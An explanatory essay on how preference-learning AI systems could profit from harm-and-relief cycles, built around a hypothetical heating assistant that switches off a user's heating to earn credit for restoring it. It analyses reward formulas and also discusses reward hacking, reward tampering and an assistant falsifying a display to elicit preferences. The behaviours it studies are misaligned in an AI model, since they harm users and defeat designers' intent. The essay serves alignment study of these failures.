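# Creating a Harm in Order to Relieve It: How a Preference-Learning System Could Exploit Preference Satisfaction

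## The failure and the concepts needed to describe it

Preference learning is a family of methods for building AI systems. Developers infer what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, and train a system to act on the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Such a system can go wrong even when it infers people's preferences correctly. If it earns credit for satisfying preferences and can also bring about the circumstances that create them, it may score best through a harm-and-relief cycle, in which it makes a person worse off, restores them and earns credit for the restoration. This can work because people in discomfort want relief badly, and relief is often easy to supply.

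The idea is older than today's preference-learning systems. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) suggest judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that a clever agent will carry dirt in every morning, remove it quickly and score well. They add that the designer really wants to know how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

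Later editions move the warning into the main text. In the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again, so it no longer needs a supply from outdoors. The chapter also proposes a better measure, which awards one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Under that measure, dumping dirt loses the agent points for as long as the squares stay dirty, and cleaning them only stops the loss. Russell and Norvig (2021), in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, keep the example and add that the designer of a program for many different users cannot anticipate what each of them prefers, so the agent may have to start out uncertain about the true measure and learn more about it over time.

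*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a more general case than dirt, in which an office robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may "intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The paper classes this as reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy solution that maximises the formal objective but defeats the designer's intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for much the same thing. OpenAI's summary of the 2016 paper asks whether an agent can be trained to minimise the number of dirty surfaces in a building without causing it to create new ones to clean up. Minimising that number gives the agent no reason to create dirty surfaces, since each new one raises the count. The agent has a reason only if it is rewarded for each surface it cleans. All of these passages are hypothetical, and none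 reports a robot that behaved this way.

### A heating assistant

The better measure for the vacuum cleaner works because the designer can inspect the floor, but a person's comfort is harder to inspect. Suppose that a home assistant program controls the heating in Ana's house in winter. Her comfort is 0 in any hour when the house is warm and −10 in any hour when it is cold, so the size of the harm, D, is 10. An ordinary thermostat keeps the house warm unless the assistant intervenes. The assistant cannot measure Ana's comfort, but it receives her requests, and its developer gives it credit for each one it fulfils. It can therefore earn credit by switching the heating off, waiting until the house is cold and Ana asks for heat, and then warming the house. Ana does not know why the house went cold.

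The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) defines this process and then extends it to people whose preferences change. Time runs in steps, here of one hour. A state is the situation at one step, here a warm house or a cold one. An action is something the assistant can do at that step: switch the heating off, heat the house, or do nothing. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In Ana's house, each action has only one possible result in a given state. Switching off the heating in a warm house makes it cold, and heating a cold house makes it warm again.

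A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. One policy for Ana's house is to do nothing in every state. Another is to switch the heating off whenever the house is warm and heat the house whenever it is cold and Ana has asked, which produces repeated cycles of harm and relief.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and training pushes the agent towards policies that make the sum of these numbers large. The developer could write the reward function for Ana's house in at least two ways. A comfort reward would equal Ana's comfort in the hour after the action. A request reward would be 10 whenever the assistant turns a cold house warm at her request, and 0 otherwise. Here is what four hours of cycling earn under each reward, starting from a warm house.

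| Hour | Assistant's action | House afterwards | Comfort reward | Request reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switches heating off | cold | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | heats on request | warm | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | switches heating off | cold | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | heats on request | warm | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | | −20 | 20 |

Doing nothing for four hours earns 0 under both rules, so cycling scores 20 points lower than doing nothing under the comfort reward and 20 points higher under the request reward. The house, the actions and Ana's feelings are the same in both cases.

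The totals in the table are returns. In general the return is

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with H terms,

where r₀ is the reward from the first step, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. The table uses γ = 1, so delay costs nothing. With γ = 0.9 the request rewards shrink to 9 and 7.29, a return of 16.29, and the comfort rewards sum to −18.1. The horizon H is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. With a horizon of one hour the assistant gains nothing by switching the heating off, because the credit arrives an hour too late to count. With a horizon of two hours the credit counts, and under the request reward cycling wins.

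Calling the cold hours a harm requires a baseline against which to measure gains and losses. Carroll and colleagues also need a baseline to define an AI system's influence on a person, and they use an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. Under that policy, the thermostat would have kept Ana's house warm, so the assistant caused every cold hour in the table. Without a thermostat, the house would have gone cold anyway, and an assistant that warmed it on request would be doing Ana a real service. The request reward would credit the assistant with the same 10 points in both cases. The passive policy needs to be chosen carefully. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box, and an assistant that does nothing after switching off the heating leaves Ana in the cold.

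### What the assistant learns from Ana

The comfort reward would solve the problem, but the assistant's developer has no table of Ana's comfort to copy it from. The developer has only her behaviour: the requests she makes, the stars she gives the assistant at the end of the week, and perhaps her answers when the assistant shows her two heating schedules and asks which she prefers. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) describes training on answers of this last kind, in which developers use rankings and comparisons from people, or from language models standing in for them, to teach a model how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

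Much of this work rests on revealed preference, a preference attributed to a person based on what they chose, rather than on what they say or would want on reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats revealed preferences as one of several possible targets for alignment, alongside instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values. Ana's evening shows how much these can differ. Her instruction is to turn the heating up. Her revealed preference, judging by that request, is for a warm house over a cold one. Her ideal preference, the one she would have if she were rational and well informed, is presumably for an assistant that had never let the house go cold.

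The strict revealed-preference view leaves no room for such a gap. *Machine Love* (2023) notes that models of this kind take a person's choice to show what they truly want among the available options, which rules out addiction by axiom. Ana's case is a problem even without that strict view. The developer correctly infers from her request that she prefers warmth to cold, and more data will only confirm it. Better inference about that preference would not remove the assistant's reason to switch the heating off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that welfare economics' reliance on observed choices becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. Ana's assistant can create the occasion for her request without changing her tastes, simply by letting the house get cold.

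### Four conditions

An agent has a reason to run harm-and-relief cycles when four things hold together:

1. The agent can cause the harm.
2. The agent can relieve it.
3. Under the agent's objective, the relief earns more than the harm costs.
4. Training or planning links the harm to the later relief.

If any one of these conditions is removed, the assistant no longer gains from the cycle. An assistant that cannot override the boiler's minimum temperature cannot make the house cold. If only a visiting engineer can restart the heating, the assistant gains nothing by leaving the house cold. These precautions are sound where they are available, but they make it harder to build a useful product, because an assistant that can warm the house on request can usually leave it cold as well. Preventing the failure therefore depends mostly on the objective and on how the agent learns.

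The agent's loss from causing the harm consists of any penalty for Ana's cold hours, the resources used in the manoeuvre itself, and whatever reward the agent could have earned in the meantime. Carroll and colleagues likewise count opportunity cost when they analyse influence on preferences, which benefits the agent only if the eventual gain exceeds that cost. The request reward doesn't penalise the cold hours, so the condition holds trivially. Under less extreme objectives, whether it holds depends on the weights on relief and harm, the delay between them, and what the agent gives up in each cycle.

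An agent can connect harm with relief through planning or through trial and error. If it plans with a model of the house, it can work out the whole sequence in advance. If it learns by trial and error, it doesn't need that foresight. When a few accidental outages happen to precede requests that it then fulfils, and training passes some of the credit back to the earlier step, outages will become more frequent. A short horizon can keep an agent from connecting the two. Carroll and colleagues observe that an agent cannot carry out, during training, a form of influence that takes more steps than its training horizon allows, and the same reasoning applies to a two-hour heating cycle and a one-hour horizon. They also caution that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. For example, a developer might train Ana's assistant one hour at a time and then choose among several trained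 versions by their total credit over a month. That selection would favour a version that happened to let houses go cold, even though no training step covered more than an hour.

None of the four conditions mentions malice, or any understanding on the agent's part that Ana suffers.

Three other failures are easily confused with this one. In the first, an agent changes people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The assistant would do this if it gradually accustomed Ana to 16 degrees, as would the traffic system that Krakovna and colleagues imagine, which nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. In the heating cycle, however, Ana wants a warm house throughout. In the second, an agent falsifies the measurement. The cleaning robot in Amodei and colleagues' paper does this by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. An agent might also rewrite the program that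 computes its reward, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats as reward function tampering. Ana's assistant leaves its instruments alone, and the house really does go from cold to warm. In the third, an agent does harm as an unintended side effect, like a robot that knocks over a vase on the shortest path to its goal. That robot would earn the same reward if no vase were in the way, but Ana's assistant earns none unless the house first goes cold.

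## How choices record the relief but not the harm

Ana's developer could use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what she wants from her behaviour. The method assumes that people act optimally, or nearly so. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a big limitation when people are still finding out how to get what they want. If Ana has just moved in and doesn't know how slowly the house warms up, she may ask for heat too late, and the system may infer that she tolerates the cold.

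*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises a different problem. A robot that infers from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. The paper's remedy is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward as their payoff. Only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and revises it as it watches the human act, so the robot gains from learning and the human gains from teaching it.

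In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reduces the approach to three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. For Ana, "realising preferences" could mean making her hours as good as possible by her own standards, which the assistance game rewards. It could also mean fulfilling as many of her requests as possible, which rewards the harm-and-relief cycle.

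Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's judgments of responses and train the language model to score well on it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF fits into the assistance-game framework if the human can only choose between two trajectories, or sequences of events, that the assistant has produced.

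### The noisy-choice formula

People don't always pick what they like best, so a system that learns from choices needs a rule linking choices to preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and several other kinds of feedback as choices under one such rule, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks an option x is proportional to exp(β × U(x)), where U(x) is the utility of x to that person:

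P(x) = exp(β·U(x)) / Σ exp(β·U(y)),

where the sum runs over every option y that the person could have picked, including x. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The system runs the rule backwards using Bayes' theorem, raising its confidence in utility functions that make the observed choice likely.

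When there are only two options, the probability depends on the difference between their utilities. Suppose Ana's house is cold and the assistant offers to heat it. Her comfort in the next hour is 0 if she accepts and −10 if she declines. With β = 0.2, the formula gives exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)), so she accepts 88% of such offers. The table repeats the calculation for a milder and a harsher cold. Its last column gives the price at which heating and staying cold are equally attractive to her, assuming one euro is worth 5 points of comfort. All of these figures are calculated for an invented case and do not come from an experiment.

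| Ana's comfort in the cold house | Free offers of heat she accepts | Price at which she accepts half the time |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 73% | €1 |
| −10 | 88% | €2 |
| −20 | 98% | €4 |

A worse harm therefore raises both the inferred strength of her preference and the amount she would pay to satisfy it. Repeated acceptances also make the inference more certain. If the system initially assigns equal probability to −5 and −20, ten acceptances in a row raise the probability of −20 to about 95%. An assistant that lets the house get colder before offering heat will record stronger preferences and count them all as satisfied.

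The record is accurate, since Ana does want heat more when she is colder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the noisy-choice rule for treating mistakes as random, when people make systematic ones such as overweighting losses or responding to how someone frames a question. That criticism matters for preference learning in general, but the table would look much the same even if Ana made no mistakes.

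### The missing refusal

In the table, Ana is already cold when the assistant makes its offer. Suppose the system instead evaluates the whole two hours, including the hour when the house went cold. Accepting is then worth −10 + 0 = −10, and declining is worth −10 − 10 = −20. The difference is still 10. In the formula, the earlier hour multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−2), which cancels. The factor would cancel even if that hour had been ten times worse. Her choice therefore provides no information about what happened to her before she made it.

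Staying warm for both hours would have been worth 0, better than either option Ana had. If the assistant had asked her at the start whether to keep the house warm or let it go cold and reheat it later, then by the same formula she would have chosen to stay warm 88% of the time, and the system would have recorded an objection to the cooling. The assistant never asked, so she had no chance to refuse. Gabriel points out that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually encounter, and gives the example of emergencies, which are too rare to leave much of a record. In Ana's case, the assistant determines which choices she encounters.

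Knowing which options a person considered is harder than it looks. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, a robot learned from a simulated person's route across a grid containing lava. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and had to demonstrate a long one that touched the lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a lava-free route and rejected it, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward and performed worse. But in random tests of five kinds of mistake about the options, the median loss was zero for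 each kind, though a few cases were severe.

The system could misread Ana's request in the same way. If it assumes that a continuously warm house was among her options, it will infer that she preferred a cold hour followed by heating, and shift its confidence towards utility functions in which she enjoys the cycle. It can also misread her inaction. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue, so letting it continue is also evidence. Ana doesn't stop the assistant because she doesn't know that it turned off the heating, but a system that treats her inaction as a choice will count it as approval.

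Gabriel has three further objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences, but only the third applies to this failure. The first is that people prefer things that harm them, whether through ignorance, addiction or a steep discounting of the future, but Ana's wish for a warm house is good for her. The second concerns preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious, and Ana's case involves no such preferences. The third is that preferences adapt to circumstances. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel observes that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they deserve.

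Adaptation would affect Ana differently over time. At first, going without heat makes her want it more. After a winter of cold spells, she might come to think of a two-hour wait as normal, complain less and still give the assistant five stars, which would make the harm even harder to find in the record. In the IEAI brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) adds that people's surroundings may constrain their actions, so what they do may not match what they value. Here the assistant creates the constraint. Keeping only well-informed preferences would not help much, because even if Ana knew everything, she would still ask for heat when she was cold. Her answer would change only if someone asked her about the assistant's conduct over the whole day.

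### Learning the whole utility function

A defender of preference learning can reply that the system already has the information it needs. It has learned from Ana's acceptances that a cold hour is 10 points worse than a warm one, and that figure applies equally to the hour in which the assistant switches the heating off. If the objective adds up the inferred gain from each satisfied request, it reproduces the request reward, under which cycling the heating earns more than keeping her warm. The same inferred preference can instead be used to add up the utility of every hour, which reproduces the comfort reward and makes cycling the worse choice. Under this hourly objective, strong evidence that Ana hates the cold gives the system more reason to keep her warm.

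The assistance game gives this reply a formal basis, since the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their paper with Russell and Norvig's vacuum robot, as an example of a wrong objective that people might write by hand. Russell cites a result that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, under certain assumptions about its starting probabilities. An assistant that leaves Ana worse off than she would be without one would be a poor solution to the game.

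The reply succeeds against the simplest version of the worry, because inferring preferences from choices doesn't by itself reward harm. The failure occurs only if the objective counts satisfied choices and leaves out the person's inferred welfare over the whole period. But the reply depends on the system attaching utility to the right things, and a record of requests alone may not be enough to determine what those are.

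Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Gabriel calls this the problem of degeneracy, a term he takes from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Two reward functions fit Ana's requests equally well. In the first, warm hours are worth 0 and cold hours −10. In the second, steady warmth and steady cold are both worth 0, and she gets 10 points of pleasure each time a cold house warms up. Under both, accepting heat is worth 10 points more than declining it, so both predict the same acceptances. A robot in an assistance game that assigned enough probability to the second function would run the cycle, because doing so would increase its estimate of Ana's total reward.

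Other evidence could separate these hypotheses. If Ana liked being warmed up that much, she would sometimes turn off her own thermostat just to turn it on again. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Their algorithm infers preferences from that initial state, including side effects the robot should avoid. If Ana had kept her house at 20 degrees all winter, that would be good evidence that she likes it steadily warm. The evidence has to predate the assistant's interference, because the temperature of a house the assistant has cooled mostly reflects what the assistant did.

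Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think that behaviour alone can never be enough to work out what people value, because the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of values and irrationality. Developers therefore have to add what the paper calls normative assumptions, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and that this is not a good thing. In Ana's house, an assumption that shivering people are badly off would serve the same purpose. That one is easy to write down, but Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write a complete list.

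### Where actual training signals fall

The reward models used in RLHF have a related gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that they learn judgments tied to a context, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than judgments of what is good for the user as a whole. If people only compare two replies to the same request, then under the noisy-choice formula, adding the same constant to both replies' scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine how much better one reply is than another, but not how a situation in which Ana needs help compares with one in which she doesn't. If the developer sets the score of an unhelpful reply at zero in every situation, heating a cold house earns 10 and leaving a warm one alone earns 0, which reproduces the request reward even though the developer never decided to reward requests.

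The information a feedback signal can carry depends on the options the person is choosing between. The table applies Jeon and colleagues' description of feedback to four common kinds.

| Signal | What the person chooses between | Whether a harm the system caused earlier lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two replies | Two replies to the same request | No, because it precedes both |
| Comparison of two whole sequences | Two histories, each with its own beginning | Yes, if only one contains the harm and the rater can see it |
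| Accepted suggestion | Taking the suggestion or carrying on as things are | No, and it makes accepting more likely |
| Time spent or clicks | Continuing to use the product or doing something else | Only if the person leaves |

Training that compares single replies counts satisfied choices, but the user's problem is usually already in the prompt, so the model can't have caused it. That protection weakens when a developer gives credit across a long conversation or a multi-step task, because the model can then earn credit for repairing its own earlier mistake. Showing raters the whole sequence helps. If Ana compared a day of steady warmth with a day that included a cold spell, she would choose the warm day without needing to know who caused the cold, as long as she could see the cold spell. Experiments discussed later address whether feedback-trained models have learned to exploit such gaps.

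Accepted suggestions are more vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a coding assistant earns credit each time a programmer accepts one of its fixes. Even if the assistant introduced the bug an hour earlier, the programmer still has to choose between the fix and broken code, and accepts the fix. A developer who rewards the assistant by counting acceptances is using something close to Ana's request reward. Subtracting credit for bugs later traced to the assistant would change that, but the acceptance alone doesn't show where the bug came from.

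A system can count clicks or viewing time even when users make no explicit request. Gorman and Armstrong recount how Netflix moved from customers' DVD ratings to engagement, and eventually retention, because customers' behavior was more useful to its business than their stated opinions. They also cite an experiment that compared clicks with people's ratings and found "negative engagement", clicks users made because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A search page that hides the answer collects more of these clicks. This is closer to the harm-and-relief pattern than most examples in the literature, because the difficulty produces the activity that the system counts. Gorman and Armstrong infer that a system trained on engagement would amplify such clicks, but the experiment, as they describe it, shows only that the clicks exist, not that a system learns to produce them.

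Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to measure how far a count of choices can depart from welfare. A recommender picks one of 1,000 videos each day and scores a point when the user watches it to the end. Users respond both to features they value and to tricks such as cliff-hangers. A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos and left them with an average reward of around −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something else. One that chose the video that best fitted their preferences got them to finish only 46%, but left them at around +3. Gorman and Armstrong built the split between values and tricks into the model, so the size of the gap shows little about real platforms. The recommender also never creates a need and then meets it. The simulation does show that a system can know a person's preferences perfectly and still serve that person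 badly, because it is scored on completed videos.

### Causing a need in order to learn from it

An agent may also create a need in order to gain information. Emmons and colleagues found this motive in an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly. In their example, a person chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a great deal whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about which company made the ordinary ones. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would show only her weak preference. The assistant can alter the display so that one appears to have graphics processors. Her choice then reveals the strong preference, which the assistant can use when scheduling her later jobs.

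They prove that in some games of this kind, in every optimal pair of strategies, either the assistant interferes with what the human sees or the human doesn't simply pick what she likes best. The assistant in their example only falsifies a display, but the same reasoning extends to one that changes the situation itself, as a calculation for Ana shows. Suppose the assistant must decide whether to run the heating during each of 100 hours, and each hour of heating costs Ana the equivalent of 3 points. It thinks a cold hour is equally likely to lose her 10 points or only 1. Without more information, its best plan is to heat for all 100 hours, for a total of −300 points.

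Suppose the assistant leaves the house cold for one hour to see how Ana reacts. If her reaction shows whether she minds the cold, she loses 5.5 points on average in that hour. In the other 99 hours the assistant heats the house only if she minds, and she loses an average of 2 points an hour. The expected total is −203.5, far better than the −300 from heating every hour. An assistant working entirely for Ana's benefit would therefore make her cold on purpose. If she loses 10 points in a cold hour, as in the original example, she ends up 7 points worse off than if the assistant had heated the house from the start. The expected gain comes entirely from the possibility that she doesn't mind the cold.

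This motive does less damage than the pursuit of credit, because the assistant counts the cold hour as a loss and has no reason to repeat the test once it knows the answer. Some designs lack the motive. An article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, considers a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants a package at home and 40% confident that the user wants it at the office. If the robot acts on its current best guess, it will take a wasteful detour to avoid meeting the user, because a correction would make it fail by its current standard. Only an agent that treats the user's preferences as fixed, unknown and worth finding out has a reason to run tests. Agents in assistance games treat preferences this way, so that design can still give them a reason to cause a harm even though it removes the reward for relieving one.

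Asking is usually a better way to find out. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human and the assistant can exchange messages freely, there is always an optimal solution with no interference. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot can ask a person at any point which of two actions they prefer, and it learns when a question is informative enough to be worth the interruption. If Ana answered truthfully at the outset, the expected total would be −200 minus the trouble of answering, so asking beats the cold test unless that trouble amounts to more than 3.5 points.

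The comparison assumes that the assistant can rely on what Ana says. Li's brief describes the attitude-behaviour gap, the observed difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. This gap is a large part of the case for revealed preferences. If a developer builds the assistant to give Ana's actions more weight than her words, her answers become less useful to it, and it has a stronger reason to turn off the heating and watch what she does.

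## When payment for improvement makes harm followed by relief profitable

The request reward in Ana's house is an extreme case, because the assistant gains 10 points for relieving the cold and loses nothing for causing it. Many objectives lie between that one and a reward for comfort itself. A developer who can estimate Ana's comfort might still prefer to reward changes in it. Her comfort at any moment depends heavily on the weather and the insulation, so a change just after an action is better evidence of what the action did. Whether an assistant rewarded this way gains by making Ana cold depends on how the objective scores drops in her comfort.

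Let u₀ be Ana's comfort at the start, u₁ her comfort after the assistant's first step, and so on. A developer could use this record in at least four ways:

- add up her comfort over all the hours
- add up the hourly changes, u₁ − u₀, u₂ − u₁ and so on, counting falls as well as rises
- add up the rises and ignore the falls
- multiply each rise by a weight a and each fall by a weight b, and subtract the weighted falls from the weighted rises

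Suppose the assistant switches off the heating in a warm house and warms it again four steps later, so that Ana spends four hours at −10. The table gives the return from this one cycle, first without discounting and then with γ = 0.95. Leaving the house warm earns 0 under every objective.

| Objective | One cycle, γ = 1 | One cycle, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of comfort | −40 | −37.1 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | −1.9 |
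| Sum of improvements only | +10 | +8.1 |
| Weighted changes, a = 1 and b = 0.5 | +5 | +3.1 |

### The condition for a profitable cycle

The weighted objective includes two of the others as special cases, so one condition covers all three. Setting a = b = 1 gives the sum of changes, and setting b = 0 gives the sum of improvements.

When the assistant causes the harm, Ana's comfort falls by D and the assistant loses b × D. After k steps her comfort rises by D again and the assistant earns a × D, which is worth γ^k × a × D at the time of the harm. Let c be the agent's cost per cycle, valued at the same moment, including the resources it uses and any reward it gives up in the meantime. The cycle pays when

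γ^k × a × D > b × D + c.

With D = 10, a = 1, b = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and k = 4, the left side is 0.8145 × 10, or about 8.1, and the right side is 5 + c. The assistant gains about 3.1 points per cycle before costs. If it starts a new cycle in the hour after each relief, its discounted total over an indefinitely long winter is about 13.9.

Discounting limits how long the assistant can profitably leave Ana cold. At these weights and with no other costs, the cycle gains points for delays of up to 13 hours and loses points from 14 hours onwards. Shorter delays earn more per cycle, with 4.5 points for reheating after one hour, and they allow more cycles. An assistant free to choose its timing would therefore put Ana through many short cold spells. Setting b, the weight on falls, to 0.82 would make the four-hour cycle unprofitable, but stopping the one-hour cycle takes a weight of at least 0.95.

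The size of the harm, D, affects whether a cycle is profitable only when each cycle carries a fixed deduction, c. The assistant's profit is D × (γ^k × a − b) − c. If c is 0, changing D scales the profit but never changes its sign. If c is 4, the assistant loses about 0.9 points by cooling the house until Ana's comfort is −10, but gains about 2.3 by cooling it until her comfort is −20. A fixed deduction, such as a charge each time the boiler restarts, can therefore make mild harms unprofitable while leaving severe ones profitable.

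With a = b = 1, the left side is still about 8.1, but the right side rises to 10 + c. No other delay or size of harm makes cycling profitable, because γ^k is never more than 1 and c is never negative. But without discounting or costs, the two sides are equal and the assistant is indifferent between cycling and leaving Ana alone. Any small extra reward for relief, such as a good rating from a grateful Ana, would then make it prefer cycling.

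The weights in the condition are the ones the assistant's training actually applies, whatever the developer intended. A developer may choose equal weights and still end up with a small b if the data include the relief but not the harm, as with a record of Ana's requests.

### What the sum of changes leaves out

Without discounting, the sum of changes simplifies:

(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (u_H − u_(H−1)) = u_H − u₀.

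In this telescoping sum, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the final comfort minus the initial comfort. If the house ends up as warm as it began, the total is 0 no matter how many cycles the assistant has run.

The same cancellation means the score doesn't depend on how long Ana was cold. Four cold hours and forty cold hours both score 0 as long as the house is warm at the end, while the sum of comfort is −40 for four hours and −400 for forty. Suppose the assistant also earns 1 point for each hour of fuel it saves. It then gains 4 points under the sum of changes by leaving her cold for four hours, and 40 points by leaving her cold for forty. It loses 36 and 360 points under the sum of comfort. An assistant rewarded for changes has no reason to make Ana cold just to warm her again, but it will let her go cold for almost any other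 benefit.

Language models have a version of this problem. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that an objective based only on whether the final answer is correct scores a model the same whether it keeps a correct answer or discards it and recovers it later. They report that models trained for accuracy alone increasingly do the latter.

Discounting restores some of the missing information. If γ is less than 1 and the horizon is unlimited, each u_t counts with weight γ^(t−1) as the end of one change and with weight −γ^t as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

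(u₁ − u₀) + γ(u₂ − u₁) + γ²(u₃ − u₂) + … = (1 − γ)(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) − u₀.

The assistant cannot affect u₀, so the discounted sum of changes ranks policies exactly as the discounted sum of comfort does, but it scales the differences between them by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95 this factor is one twentieth, which is why the table shows −1.9 in one row and −37.1 in another. The smaller scale matters when the assistant has any other source of reward. Four hours of saved fuel add 3.7 points after discounting, which outweighs a loss of 1.9 but not one of 37.1. As γ approaches 1, the weight on the cold hours approaches zero.

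Summing comfort avoids these problems, but only if a person who has been harmed and restored scores no higher than one who was never harmed. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) gives a hypothetical example that breaks this condition, in which a robot nanny pushes a child into a lake in order to rescue it. A child in the water scores −0.2, a rescued child scores 0.5, and doing nothing scores 0, so pushing and rescuing adds up to 0.3. The objective only sums the scores of states and contains no explicit payment for improvement, but scoring a rescued child at 0.5 has the same effect. "Rescued" describes the child's history, and a child just out of the lake is at best as well off as one who stayed on the shore. If the designer scored both at 0, the push would lose the robot 0.2. Ana's comfort in a warm house is 0 whether or not the house was ever cold,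 so the comfort reward gives no bonus for restoring warmth.

Yun and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of states. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because a robot that finds a child in the water gets 0.15 whether it rescues the child once or rescues it, pushes it back in and rescues it again. Two other rules count only the bad states that arise after the starting point, and one of them gives less weight to repeats. Both give the single rescue 0, and they give the sequence with the push −0.1 and −0.05, so the robot has no reason to push. But under these rules, a rescue only spares the robot the −0.15 penalty for going home and leaving the child in the water. Neither rule accounts for who caused a bad state, so if the child slipped in by itself a minute after the robot arrived, the robot would get the same penalty as if it had pushed the child.

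### Potential-based shaping

In the 1990s, robotics researchers began to reward agents for progress as well as success, and ran into cycles of behavior that agents could repeat for reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward while approaching the goal and losing nothing while moving away. A system rewarded for every increase in a person's comfort, and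 not penalized for decreases, would have the same incentive. The bicycle agent harmed nobody, but it created the distance that it was then rewarded for closing.

Klassen (2016) gives a simplified version in lecture slides about a later paper on shaping. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point for each step and earning 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this for ever it eventually earns more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the pair of steps loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

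The later paper, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turns this repair into a general theorem and traces several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack the required form. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward R whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the reward R + F is also optimal with R alone, and the reverse. When γ = 1 it needs some further conditions, chiefly that every policy eventually reaches a final state after which there is no more reward.

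The reason is again a telescoping sum. Over H steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term vanishes as H grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

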